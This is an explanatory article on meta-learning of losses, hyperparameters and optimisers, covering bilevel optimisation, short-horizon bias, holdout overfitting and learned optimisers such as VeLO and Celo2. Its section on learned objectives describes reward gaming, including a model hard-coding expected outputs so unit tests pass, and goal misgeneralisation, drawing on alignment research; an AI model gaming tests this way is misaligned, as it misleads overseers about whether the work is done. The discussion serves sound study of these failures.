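# Meta-learning of loss functions, hyperparameters and data sampling: what it guarantees about the goal a model learns

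## How an outer loop tunes training, and what a learned objective is

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a family of machine-learning methods in which one learning process adjusts another. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters of a model, which are the numbers that determine its outputs. It changes them step by step to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, or to raise a reward. Before training begins, someone has to choose how large each step should be, which loss to use, and which examples to include and how often. In meta-learning, a second process makes some of these choices, trains a model, measures the result and revises the choices.

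An engineer building a spam filter can run an outer loop by hand. She trains the filter on 10,000 labelled emails, with a penalty on large parameters (weight decay) that discourages it from memorising odd details. To choose the strength of the penalty, she trains five filters, each with a different strength, counts each filter's mistakes on 1,000 emails held out of training, and picks the strength that gave the fewest. Each training run is an inner loop, and trying strengths and comparing filters is the outer loop. The strength of the penalty is a meta-parameter (the older word is hyperparameter), and the count of mistakes on the held-out emails is the meta-objective.

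Her five-way comparison is already an optimisation algorithm, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, but it explores very little. A pool of n examples yields 2ⁿ possible training sets, and nobody tries more than a handful. Stronger outer loops can adjust millions of settings, the update rule or the reward itself. Working out what one may conclude about the resulting model is a separate and harder problem.

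### The two-level problem

Write θ for the model's parameters and η for the meta-parameters. The outer loop solves

choose η to minimise L_outer(θ*(η)), where θ*(η) is the θ that minimises L_inner(θ, η).

Here L_inner is the training loss and L_outer is the meta-objective. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, trace this bilevel form to the economist von Stackelberg's 1934 work on a leader who moves first and a follower who then makes the best reply. The outer loop corresponds to the leader.

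The meta-parameters η usually do not appear in L_outer. Weight decay, for example, is part of the training loss but not of the count of missed spam. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) splits the meta-gradient, the derivative of the meta-objective with respect to η, into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through the trained parameters. In hyperparameter tuning the direct part is often zero. That leaves only the indirect part, which depends on dθ*/dη, the rate at which the trained parameters change as η changes.

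The formula also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. This takes too much compute for a large network, so in practice θ*(η) means whatever the training run returns, which is how Engstrom and colleagues define it from the start. The choice of definition matters for some settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). If the loss has a single minimum, the learning rate changes the route to it but not its location, so it has no effect under the strict definition, even though it can determine whether training works in practice.

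Meta-learning in the narrower sense averages L_outer over a family of tasks. The hope is that the resulting training method will also do well on tasks outside the training sample, which *Beyond backpropagation* (2022) describes as "assumed to be similar" to those in it.

### Three ways to solve it

**Trial and selection** needs only the scores of training runs, not derivatives of the training process. By Lorraine and colleagues' rule of thumb, random search copes with about one to five hyperparameters and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials to choose the next one, with up to about a hundred. Beyond that, both tend to break down. Evolution strategies can handle more. They add random noise to the meta-parameters many times, train with each noisy version, and move the meta-parameters towards the versions that scored well. They estimate the gradient as (1/σ) ·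 E[ε · F(η + σε)], where η is the meta-parameters, ε the random noise, σ the size of the noise, F the score after training and E an average over trials.

The compute an outer loop needs depends mainly on the number of training runs. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evolutionary search that found Lion, an update rule written as a short formula, evaluated 30,000 candidates for a single seed. Searches in which a language model proposes the next candidate typically evaluate tens of candidates.

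**Unrolling** treats the whole training run as one calculation and differentiates it. Each step computes the next state from the current one, so the chain rule gives the effect of η on the final model as the sum of its effects at every step, each carried forward through the later steps.

A model with one parameter is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the training data pull θ towards 3 and the held-out data favour 2, with η as the strength of weight decay:

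L_inner = ½(θ − 3)² + ½ηθ², and L_outer = ½(θ − 2)².

Complete training ends at θ* = 3/(1 + η), so the best η is 0.5. At η = 0, the trained θ changes at a rate of −3 per unit of added weight decay. Unrolling gradient descent from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.5 gives a rate of 0 after one step, −0.75 after two, −1.5 after three and about −2.4 after five. An outer loop with a horizon of one step would therefore never change weight decay, even though weight decay is the only thing worth changing in this problem.

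Liao and colleagues call this error truncation bias. Practitioners knowingly accept it. Goldie and colleagues note that people who compute meta-gradients in reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually cut the unrolled stretch short, because derivatives explode or vanish over long stretches. Lengthening the stretch does not always reduce the error at first. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) studies cases in which the model's parameters approach their end point steadily while the error in the derivative grows for a while before it shrinks. The paper's bound on that error contains the term k·ρᵏ⁻¹, where k is the number of steps and ρ, a number below 1, is the factor by which each step reduces the distance to the end point. When k is small, the growth of k can outweigh the decay of ρᵏ⁻¹, so the term can rise before it falls. Leaving the earliest steps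 out of the derivative reduces the problem and saves memory.

Memory is the other obstacle, since the standard method works backwards through training and needs every intermediate state. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that storing them all would take terabytes even for a toy problem with handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and reruns stretches of training to recover the others, so storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. It computes exact meta-gradients for models with billions of parameters over thousands of steps. On standard training routines, however, these meta-gradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation, which Engstrom and colleagues connect to a jagged relation between settings and results. They had to redesign the training routine to make this relation smoother before the gradients were useful.

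**Implicit differentiation** ignores the route and looks only at the end point. At a minimum the gradient of L_inner is zero. If η changes slightly, θ* has to change by just enough to keep that gradient at zero, and solving for the change gives

dθ*/dη = −[∂²L_inner/∂θ²]⁻¹ · ∂²L_inner/∂θ∂η.

In the one-parameter example at η = 0, the first factor is 1 and the second is θ* = 3, so the result is −3, with no stored history needed. For a real network, the term in square brackets is a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is too large to invert exactly. Lorraine and colleagues approximate the inverse with a series. They show that the first i terms of the series give the same result as unrolling i steps around the minimum, and that under suitable conditions this result converges to the implicit answer as i grows. A cruder approximation replaces the matrix with the identity.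 This discards all information about curvature and, as Liao and colleagues observe, is equivalent to unrolling a single step.

Memory use stays constant, but *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that the iterative solvers add errors and make the method numerically less stable than some truncated alternatives. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the matrix involved is invertible. Because the method uses only the end point of training, it cannot easily be used to tune the optimiser's settings, such as the learning rate.

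### What the trained model pursues

All three methods produce a training setup whose model scores well. The mathematics contains no term for the model's goal, if the model has one.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for. For example, a designer may search through possible bottle cap shapes for one that keeps water in, but the cap itself does no searching. A neural network might be like the cap, or it might run its own search, comparing possible plans against some internal criterion. They call a network that runs such a search a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they translate as "below", and call its criterion the mesa-objective. The outer loop of meta-learning is instead above ordinary training.

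Nobody can yet reliably read such a criterion out of a large network, so a looser definition is more useful here. The *learned objective* is the goal that best describes what the trained model pursues, including in situations unlike its training. It is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, the goal an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. An observer could infer a goal even for a bottle cap, but that goal would be "behave like a bottle cap", which is true but uninformative.

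*Outer alignment* is the problem of making the stated objective, the loss or reward that someone wrote down, match the intended goal. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the learned objective match the stated one. Hubinger and colleagues use the second term only for networks that search internally, but using it more broadly is convenient and loses little. They illustrate inner misalignment with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, the agent earns the same reward whether it learns to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may then walk competently to the furniture, even though nothing was wrong with the stated objective.

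Designers state a meta-objective, an outer loop picks an inner loss or reward that serves it, and the model learns from that loss or reward. The inner loss need not resemble anything a person wants, as long as models trained on it score well on the meta-objective. Shaping the training process is therefore a separate task from specifying a goal.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, rather than specifying a goal. If a robot is rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training reinforces the computations for spotting and carrying rubbish, because the network was running those when the reward came. Training reinforces thoughts about the reward signal only if the network already had them. Some object that training selects for agents that collect reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly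 for everything that correlated with reward, and that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care about it. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* extends the argument to the split between inner and outer alignment. It argues that if a loss is a tool for shaping a network, it does not have to capture what anyone wants, and that requiring it to do so makes alignment harder.

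The point about selection seems right, but it is weaker than the essay's title. It leaves open what a model will seek and does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Turner limits the claim to one class of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, and admits to not having analysed models that first learn from text. Language models do learn from text first, and that text contains plenty about reward, so they may well already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was sceptical of much of the essay, agreed in a comment on it that policies learned by reinforcement are "probably not purely described as optimizing anything". A model may have no single objective, but rather a bundle of habits that resembles one goal in some situations and a different goal in others. "The learned objective" would then summarise the model's behaviour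 only in a limited range of situations.

### Proxies and gaming

A *proxy* is a measure or goal that agrees with the intended one in most tested situations but differs from it in others. *Gaming* means raising the measured score in ways the designers would reject. Suppose a team wants working software and rewards a model for a proxy, passing unit tests. The model games the proxy if it writes the expected answers directly into the program, so that the tests pass but the program does nothing useful. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls this reward hacking, the usual term in reinforcement learning, and warns that a learned approximation of the true reward has its own dangers, since it may overlook side effects or encourage a system to seek power.

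Walking to the red furniture lowers the maze agent's score, so this failure is different from gaming. The agent has kept its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. A model with a good training score may be gaming the score, or may have earned it as intended and still pursue the wrong goal after training.

An outer loop also allows gaming at a second level. The model can exploit the inner reward, and the search over η can exploit the meta-objective by finding a training setup that produces models that score well but nobody would want.

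### Four things one might want guaranteed

People who call a meta-learning method reliable may have any of these in mind:

1. Training converges.
2. The meta-objective's score holds on fresh data of the same kind.
3. The trained model respects a stated behavioural limit.
4. The model pursues the intended goal in new situations.

Mehmood and colleagues show that training converges if every step is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The parameters then converge to a single end point at a geometric rate, and the unrolled derivative eventually converges too. Gradient descent with a suitable step size meets this condition when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, roughly like a bowl with one bottom. A deep network's loss does not have this shape, so such results apply to it only near a minimum, if at all. They also do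 not show whether the end point is a good one.

A strong outer loop can overfit its validation data, the held-out examples it uses for scoring. Lorraine and colleagues gave every weight in an image classifier its own weight-decay setting, more than 50 million in all, and tuned these settings on a deliberately tiny set of validation images. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on those images but did far worse on test images that neither loop had used. Once an outer loop has optimised against validation data, the score on that data no longer reliably measures performance on new data. *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) proves a bound on the average gap between validation and test performance for unrolled tuning, and shows that penalties at both levels can reduce the overfitting. Lorraine and colleagues recommend using a larger validation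 share when there are many hyperparameters, then retraining on all the data.

A behavioural limit can hold by construction if someone can state it as a property of a function. Goldie and colleagues describe a learned component of a reinforcement-learning algorithm that has to be non-negative everywhere and zero when the agent's policy has not changed. Its designers chose a network architecture that always meets both conditions, so the outer loop cannot break them. That limit applies to the training rule, though, not to the behaviour of the agent it trains. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that verification of trained networks mostly covered relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether an answer stays the same under a specified change to an image. "Does not pursue a dangerous goal" has no such formal statement. Adding a penalty to the meta-objective discourages violations but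 does not rule them out.

People concerned with safety mostly want the fourth guarantee, and the first three don't provide it. The maze agent's training can converge, its score can hold up on a thousand new mazes as long as the doors are red, and it can obey a rule against walking through walls, yet it may still have learned to seek red things instead of doors. Nothing in the training data favours one goal over the other, so a better inner or outer optimiser wouldn't help. A maze with a blue door would, but someone has to think of adding one or build a process that finds it.

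## Tuning learning rates and other hyperparameters on short runs

A learning rate is about the simplest thing an outer loop can tune, and the designers just want it to produce a low loss at the end of training. Full training runs take a lot of compute, so the outer loop usually compares learning rates on short runs, and the designers hope the ranking holds for full ones. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) show in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that it often doesn't. Short runs favour learning rates that are too small, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, which the researchers call short-horizon bias.

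In the weight-decay example, a short horizon made the outer loop underestimate the benefit of a setting. A short run can also rank learning rates in the wrong order.

### The noisy quadratic

Wu and colleagues start from a loss simple enough to analyse exactly. It is a bowl with several independent directions,

L = ½ Σ hᵢθᵢ²,

where hᵢ is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as θᵢ moves away from its best value of 0. (Their version adds a constant that no learning rate can change.) Networks usually train on small random batches of data, which makes each gradient noisy. To imitate this, the model shifts the bottom of the bowl at random before every step, with variance σᵢ² in direction i. A step with learning rate α then turns θᵢ into (1 − αhᵢ)θᵢ + αhᵢσᵢξ, where ξ is fresh noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Let mᵢ be the average of θᵢ². Squaring and averaging the new θᵢ gives

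mᵢ′ = (1 − αhᵢ)²mᵢ + α²hᵢ²σᵢ².

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is the error that the noise adds. Raising a small learning rate shrinks the first term and increases the second.

An outer loop with a horizon of one step wants the α that minimises ½ Σ hᵢmᵢ′. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = Σ hᵢ²mᵢ / Σ hᵢ³(mᵢ + σᵢ²).

The steep directions keep the learning rate low because the curvature is cubed in the denominator but only squared in the numerator. Noise in a steep direction raises the loss immediately, while progress in a shallow direction takes hundreds of steps to show.

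Two directions are enough to show the effect. Let the curvatures be 1 and 0.01, the noise variance 1 in both directions, and the starting errors m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 100. The starting loss is ½(1 × 0 + 0.01 × 100) = 0.5, all of it in the shallow direction. The one-step formula gives a first learning rate of 0.01/1.0001, or about 0.01. When recomputed at every step, the rate rises to about 0.018 near step 200 and falls to about 0.014 by step 1,000.

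| Learning rate | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the next step, recomputed each time | 0.49995 | 0.36 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Constant 0.175 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 0.5, then a straight line to zero over the last 100 steps | 0.62 | 0.016 |
| 0.5, then 1/4, 1/5, … 1/103 over the last 100 steps | 0.62 | 0.005 |

The rule with the lowest loss after one step has the highest loss of the five after a thousand. A constant rate of 0.5 first raises the loss to about 0.65 and takes about 40 steps to bring it back below 0.5, so an outer loop with a horizon of 30 steps would reject it. By step 1,000 it has almost eliminated the error in the shallow direction. The remaining error is noise in the steep direction, where m₁ settles at 1/3, the solution of m = 0.25m + 0.25, and contributes a loss of 1/6.

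Lowering the learning rate at the end removes most of that noise. With one direction of curvature 1 and noise variance 1, the best rate for the next step is m/(m + 1), and each step at that rate raises 1/m by exactly 1. In the last row of the table, 1/m therefore rises from 3 to 103 over the final 100 steps, leaving a loss of about 0.005.

That final stretch follows the one-step rule because, as Wu and colleagues prove, when there is only one direction, the learning rate that is best for one step is also best for every longer horizon. Greedy choices of the learning rate and momentum (a running average of past steps) are also optimal when there is no noise. The bias arises only with both noise and unequal curvature, and most neural-network training has both.

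They also ran a version with 1,000 directions for 250 steps. A schedule optimised for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed setting and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. The optimised schedule kept its rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began lowering the rate. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) finds a similar shape in a different theoretical model. In one regime of that model, the best schedule of this type holds the highest stable rate and then decays it, and the decay takes up a smaller share of training as runs get longer.

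### The same bias in neural networks

Results on a quadratic might not hold for a neural network, so Wu and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a small network with two hidden layers and used an outer loop to choose the starting learning rate and how sharply it decayed, with horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best decay exponents for the shortest and longest horizons differed by more than two orders of magnitude. When they trained networks for the full 20,000 steps, the schedule chosen at 100 steps left a training loss over a thousand times larger than the schedule chosen at 20,000. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the network with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

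A second experiment used a five-step lookahead to adjust the learning rate and momentum during training on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The outer loop quickly cut the learning rate nearly to zero from widely different starting values, and training became very slow. Wu and colleagues then tried to remove the noise by using a single batch of data for all five steps, but this made the learning rates so large that training became unstable.

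The researchers had given the outer loop far more computation than would be practical, so that any failure would come from the meta-objective rather than from a poor search. In some early trials, a weaker search got stuck at settings that happened to work well. They warn against relying on such luck, since a better search would then make the trained network worse. This is an unusually clear case of a proxy failing when it is optimised hard, because optimising loss after 100 steps worsens loss after 20,000 steps even though both are the same quantity measured at different times.

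Short horizons remain common because long ones take more computation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) computes meta-gradients over 10 steps, which turns a network of depth 4 into a calculation of depth 40, and reports that deeper networks make such calculations less stable. Researchers who train learned optimisers, which are networks that compute the updates themselves, often lengthen the horizon gradually, as in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026). Engstrom and colleagues used their method, which avoids truncation, to tune a CIFAR-10 learning-rate schedule. They advise against using it when there are only a few hyperparameters, particularly ones that others have already tuned thoroughly by grid search.

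One could instead use short runs to make predictions about long ones. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) does this for warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. It tracks three shorter runs for between 20,000 and 64,000 steps and uses them to predict the best warm-up length for a run of 128,000 steps. Tracking them for longer reduces the prediction error at first, but then the error stays in a similar range. Extrapolation may well be the practical option for large models, but researchers still have to check it against some full-length runs.

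### The best of many trials

Suppose the engineer with the spam filter can afford to train every candidate to the end. Her measurements still come from a limited number of held-out emails. For a single filter chosen in advance and tested on n emails, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that its measured error rate is off by more than ε at 2·exp(−2nε²). With K filters, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most K times as large. Setting the total to δ and solving for ε gives

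ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured error rate is within ε of the true one. For K = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The margin would be 1.4 points for a single configuration and 3.0 for a million, so extra trials widen it only slightly, as long as the list of configurations is fixed in advance. Small test sets are a bigger problem. With her five filters and 1,000 emails, the margin is 5.1 points.

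The winner's score is also biased upwards. Imagine 1,000 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 10,000 examples, chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the best of 1,000 independent scores would be about 91%. The extra point is due to luck, so a fresh test set would not reproduce it.

The bound also assumes that the choice of configurations doesn't depend on earlier scores, but in most outer loops it does. The bound must then cover every configuration the search might have tried, not only the K it did try. Suppose a deterministic search uses only whether each new configuration beats the best so far. A thousand of these yes-or-no results allow almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible configurations, and using that number in place of K raises the margin from 2.3 points to about 19.

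This count is crude, and better methods improve on it, but adaptive reuse still needs more data in the worst case. *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017) notes that a sample size proportional to ln K is enough for K questions fixed in advance. For general adaptive questions, the required sample size scales as √K, according to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026). Going from a thousand questions to a million doubles ln K but multiplies √K by about 32.

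One defence is to reveal less about the held-out data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes letting analysts access this data only through a differentially private algorithm, whose output depends very little on any single example. Another method, the Ladder, updates a competitor's score only after a significant improvement. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* shows a limit to such protection. If a benchmark reports only best-so-far values on a fixed number of criteria, the scaling remains logarithmic, but if the number of criteria grows with ln K, the √K scaling can return. Automated researchers that test many ideas on one safety benchmark face the same problem. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling them only whether a change passed, and dividing the permitted error probability among all possible histories of decisions.

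In practice, reusing held-out data has done less harm than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One likely reason, cited in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so a search has less noise to fit. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) also found little overfitting over 200 rounds of tuning.

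Average results can hide individual runs in which tuning did harm. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs to see how often the final configuration did worse on test data than one the search had earlier ranked best. Among runs where tuning could improve the test score by more than 0.001, about 60% did not have this problem. In about 10%, the final configuration was worse than the first or default one. The problem was almost absent from some collections but affected over half the runs in two others. More data reduced it, as did repeated cross-validation, which scores each configuration on several different splits of the data. Early stopping helped only slightly.

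### Who chose the search range?

Researchers must choose which configurations to try, however many examples they hold out. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show that this choice can reverse a published conclusion. They repeated a well-known comparison on CIFAR-10 between plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately. SGD performed better when they tried a grid of learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they also tuned Adam's ε setting, the two performed essentially equally well. Confidence intervals did not reveal this problem, because they describe the variation between runs within one search range and not the effect of choosing another.

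Adam divides each step by an estimate of the recent gradient size plus ε, which is normally tiny. The search ended up with ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², so much larger than the estimate that Adam behaves almost exactly like gradient descent with momentum. Although Adam caught up with the simpler methods only by behaving like one of them, the result shows that the earlier conclusion that SGD beats Adam depended on the particular grid of hyperparameter values searched.

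To design a defence, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that tries to mislead a researcher. It picks the search ranges and random seeds, and it may discard results. A procedure is deceptive at a given time budget if the demon could, within that budget, lead the researcher to conclude a claim p, and could also lead her to conclude not-p. A defended researcher concludes p only if her ordinary analysis supports p and no strategy within the budget could have made it support not-p. A short proof in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, shows that she cannot be led to both conclusions.

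Checking every possible strategy is rarely feasible, so they offer a version for random search. The researcher splits her trials into R groups of k and accepts only conclusions that every group supports. This is safe if R ≥ √(t·e^(γk)/k), where t is the number of trials the demon has time for and γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ. They emphasise that the number of trials the researcher needs grows only with the square root of t, but it also grows exponentially with k. If one permitted distribution can make a setting up to twice as likely as another does, then γ = ln 2. With groups of 20 trials and a demon that has time for 1,000, the researcher needs about 7,200 groups, or roughly 145,000 trials.

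Cooper and colleagues used a looser rule in their experiment. They made 200 random-search runs per optimiser, drew 11 at a time, took a majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. About 79% of the verdicts went against the claim that SGD beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would reject the claim, while one who requires 80% would draw no conclusion. The defence protects against contradictory conclusions, but they say explicitly that it does not guarantee anything about which algorithm is better.

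The problem is not limited to small benchmarks. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, blame unequal tuning and poor evaluation setups for claims that newer optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a variant of Adam. After careful tuning, the fastest optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Short runs were misleading here too, because the ranking of two optimisers could reverse late in training as the learning rate decayed.

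### When many models tie

The two-level problem defined θ*(η) as the parameters that minimise the training loss, but a network with more parameters than training examples usually has infinitely many sets of parameters that do so. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) study which of these an outer loop finds. The answer depends heavily on where each inner training run starts. A cold start trains from the original initial parameters after every change to η. A warm start continues from the parameters that the last round produced, which takes much less compute and is therefore very common.

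Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starting from w = (0, 0), and an outer loop chooses its single training example. The first example has inputs (1, 0) and target 1. Any w with w₁ = 1 fits it perfectly, and gradient descent goes to the nearest such point, (1, 0). The outer loop then switches to an example with inputs (0, 1), also with target 1. A cold start begins again from (0, 0) and ends at (0, 1), which fits only the new example. A warm start continues from (1, 0) and ends at (1, 1), which fits both. The warm-started model has kept information from an example that is no longer in its training set.

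Vicol and colleagues give an extreme example of this from dataset distillation, in which the outer loop designs a tiny artificial training set to replace a large real one. They replaced 10,000 MNIST digits with one artificial image and a label that could mix all ten classes. A linear classifier trained from a cold start reached 30.7% accuracy on the original digits. With warm starts, the classifier accumulated what it learned from each version of the image and label as they changed, and it reached 90.8%. A fresh classifier trained on the final image alone reached 12.9%, barely better than guessing.

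More ordinary tuning can fail in the same way. In another test, the outer loop adjusted a network that altered training images to make better use of 50 examples. On MNIST, accuracy on the validation set was 92.8% with warm starts, 84.9% with cold starts and 9.2% after retraining with the final settings. The warm-start figure is probably too high, since the outer loop had been using the validation set, and Vicol and colleagues warn that such leakage can exaggerate performance. Retraining from scratch and testing on data that neither loop has used will reveal the failure. It does not always occur, as Vicol and colleagues mention earlier work on tuning weight decay and noise in which retraining from scratch beat the model trained while its settings were being tuned.

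The formula for implicit differentiation also fails when there are ties, because it requires inverting a curvature matrix that then has no inverse. Practical approximations still return an answer, but Vicol and colleagues show that using only a few terms of a series, or unrolling only a few training steps, mostly captures the steep directions of the training loss and neglects the shallow ones. When many outer settings also tie, the quality of the approximation affects which one the search selects.

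The maze agent's two possible goals are tied in this way. The choice between warm and cold starts can break such a tie without anyone considering what the model will do elsewhere.

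## Learned optimisers from VeLO to Celo2

A learned optimiser replaces the hand-written update rule with a small neural network, whereas tuning a learning rate changes only one part of that rule. An outer loop trains the network's parameters, which are the meta-parameters. The designers hope the network will train other people's models faster than hand-written rules do.

### A network in place of a formula

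For each parameter of a model, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients (the momentum, m) and of their squares (v). Apart from a correction early in training, it changes the parameter by −α·m/(√v + ε), where α is the learning rate. This formula takes in a few numbers and returns one, so a neural network can replace it.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* describes one standard design, a small network that takes 39 numbers for each parameter of the model being trained. These include the parameter's gradient and current value, momentum over three time spans, averages of squared gradients for the parameter and for its row and column in the weight matrix, and 11 numbers that encode how long training has run. Two hidden layers of 32 units turn these into a direction d and a magnitude s, and the parameter changes by −0.001·d·e^(0.001·s). The network itself has only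 about 2,400 parameters. It processes each of the model's parameters separately, so it can train a model of any size.

The outer loop trains the optimiser on many thousands of tasks, each with its own dataset, model and starting parameters. The designers then freeze the optimiser and try it on new tasks.

### VeLO

In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google did this on a far larger scale than anyone before them. Their optimiser has two levels. For each weight matrix in the model, a recurrent network takes summary statistics and the training loss and generates the weights of a tiny network with four units per hidden layer, which computes the update to each weight. The training tasks included image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimisers. Because losses on different tasks have different scales, they rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length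 one before averaging.

*VeLO* estimated meta-gradients with evolution strategies and trained every model to completion, which avoids the short-horizon bias of truncated runs. This took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips), or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) estimate in *Celo2* that this was about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

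VeLO's meta-objective was the training loss at the last step, so the loss may level off or even rise partway through, then drop steeply just before the end. The outer loop produced a learning-rate schedule that nobody had programmed, with signs of warm-up and a final decay. To time the decay, VeLO must be given the total number of steps in advance, a caveat that *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) also raises.

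On 83 test tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour, VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate every time. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. A single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 configurations of NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks. These tasks resembled the ones in meta-training, though, and further from them the results were worse:

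- Above about 500 million parameters, VeLO fell behind tuned baselines. (Moudgil and colleagues put the limit at 600 million.) In a run with 8 billion parameters it was unstable and did worse than an untuned baseline.
- Many runs of a language model with 100 million parameters diverged until the researchers added weight decay, which brought back a setting to tune.
- Meta-training had included runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a chemistry task, VeLO was far better than the baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but from 200,000 steps it did worse even in absolute terms.
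- In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving to the right learned only to stand still.

### Hours instead of months

Moudgil and colleagues released Celo2 in February 2026. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, on four image-classification tasks with images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. It took less compute than VeLO's meta-training partly because the outer loop learns only the update rule. The engineer sets the step size and its schedule, both of which VeLO sets itself.

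Celo2's small network proposes a change for every entry of a weight matrix. A fixed routine then makes the matrix of proposed changes approximately orthogonal, which strengthens its weak directions, and rescales it to a standard size. The routine comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser that applies it to ordinary momentum. Adam updates the embeddings and biases. Training episodes ran for 100 to 2,000 steps, and the outer loop revised the optimiser every 50 steps using a version of evolution strategies. This version keeps track of earlier random changes to the optimiser, so each revision accounts for their effect on later losses.

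Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters without instability, although this task was a million times larger than those it had learned from. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also roughly matched tuned AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO stalled. In tests on a 30-million-parameter language model, a simpler version of Celo2 reached a validation loss of 3.81 with its full recipe. The loss rose to 3.96 without rescaling the output, and to 4.42 without randomly rescaling the parameters of the training tasks.

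The contribution of the learned part is less clear. On a model with 124 million parameters, Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a variant of Celo2 that differs only in replacing momentum with the learned network's output. The final losses were 3.3559 for the Celo2 variant and 3.3564 for Muon. The variant had the lower loss for most of the run, but by the end the learned network did about as well as momentum, which is a running average of gradients. The paper does not compare Celo2 with Muon at 1.3 billion parameters, and its run at that size used half the usual amount of data per parameter.

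*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* supplies that comparison and a new training method, ELO. Meta-training normally starts each episode from a fresh model, so it uses much of its compute on early steps that the optimiser already handles well. ELO saves the model at the lowest loss of each episode and, with probability 0.8, starts the next episode from there. An optimiser with little meta-training tends to fail in the late stages of training, and resuming alone made meta-training unstable. ELO therefore begins by letting an expert, Adam or Muon, make the updates while the learned optimiser imitates them. Gradually, the learned optimiser makes more of the updates, and its own results count for more of the score. The whole procedure takes under 7 GPU-hours.

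The gains were largest for the simple 39-input design, as the accuracies on ImageNet show:

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 (convolutional network) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| 39-input network | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| 39-input network with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
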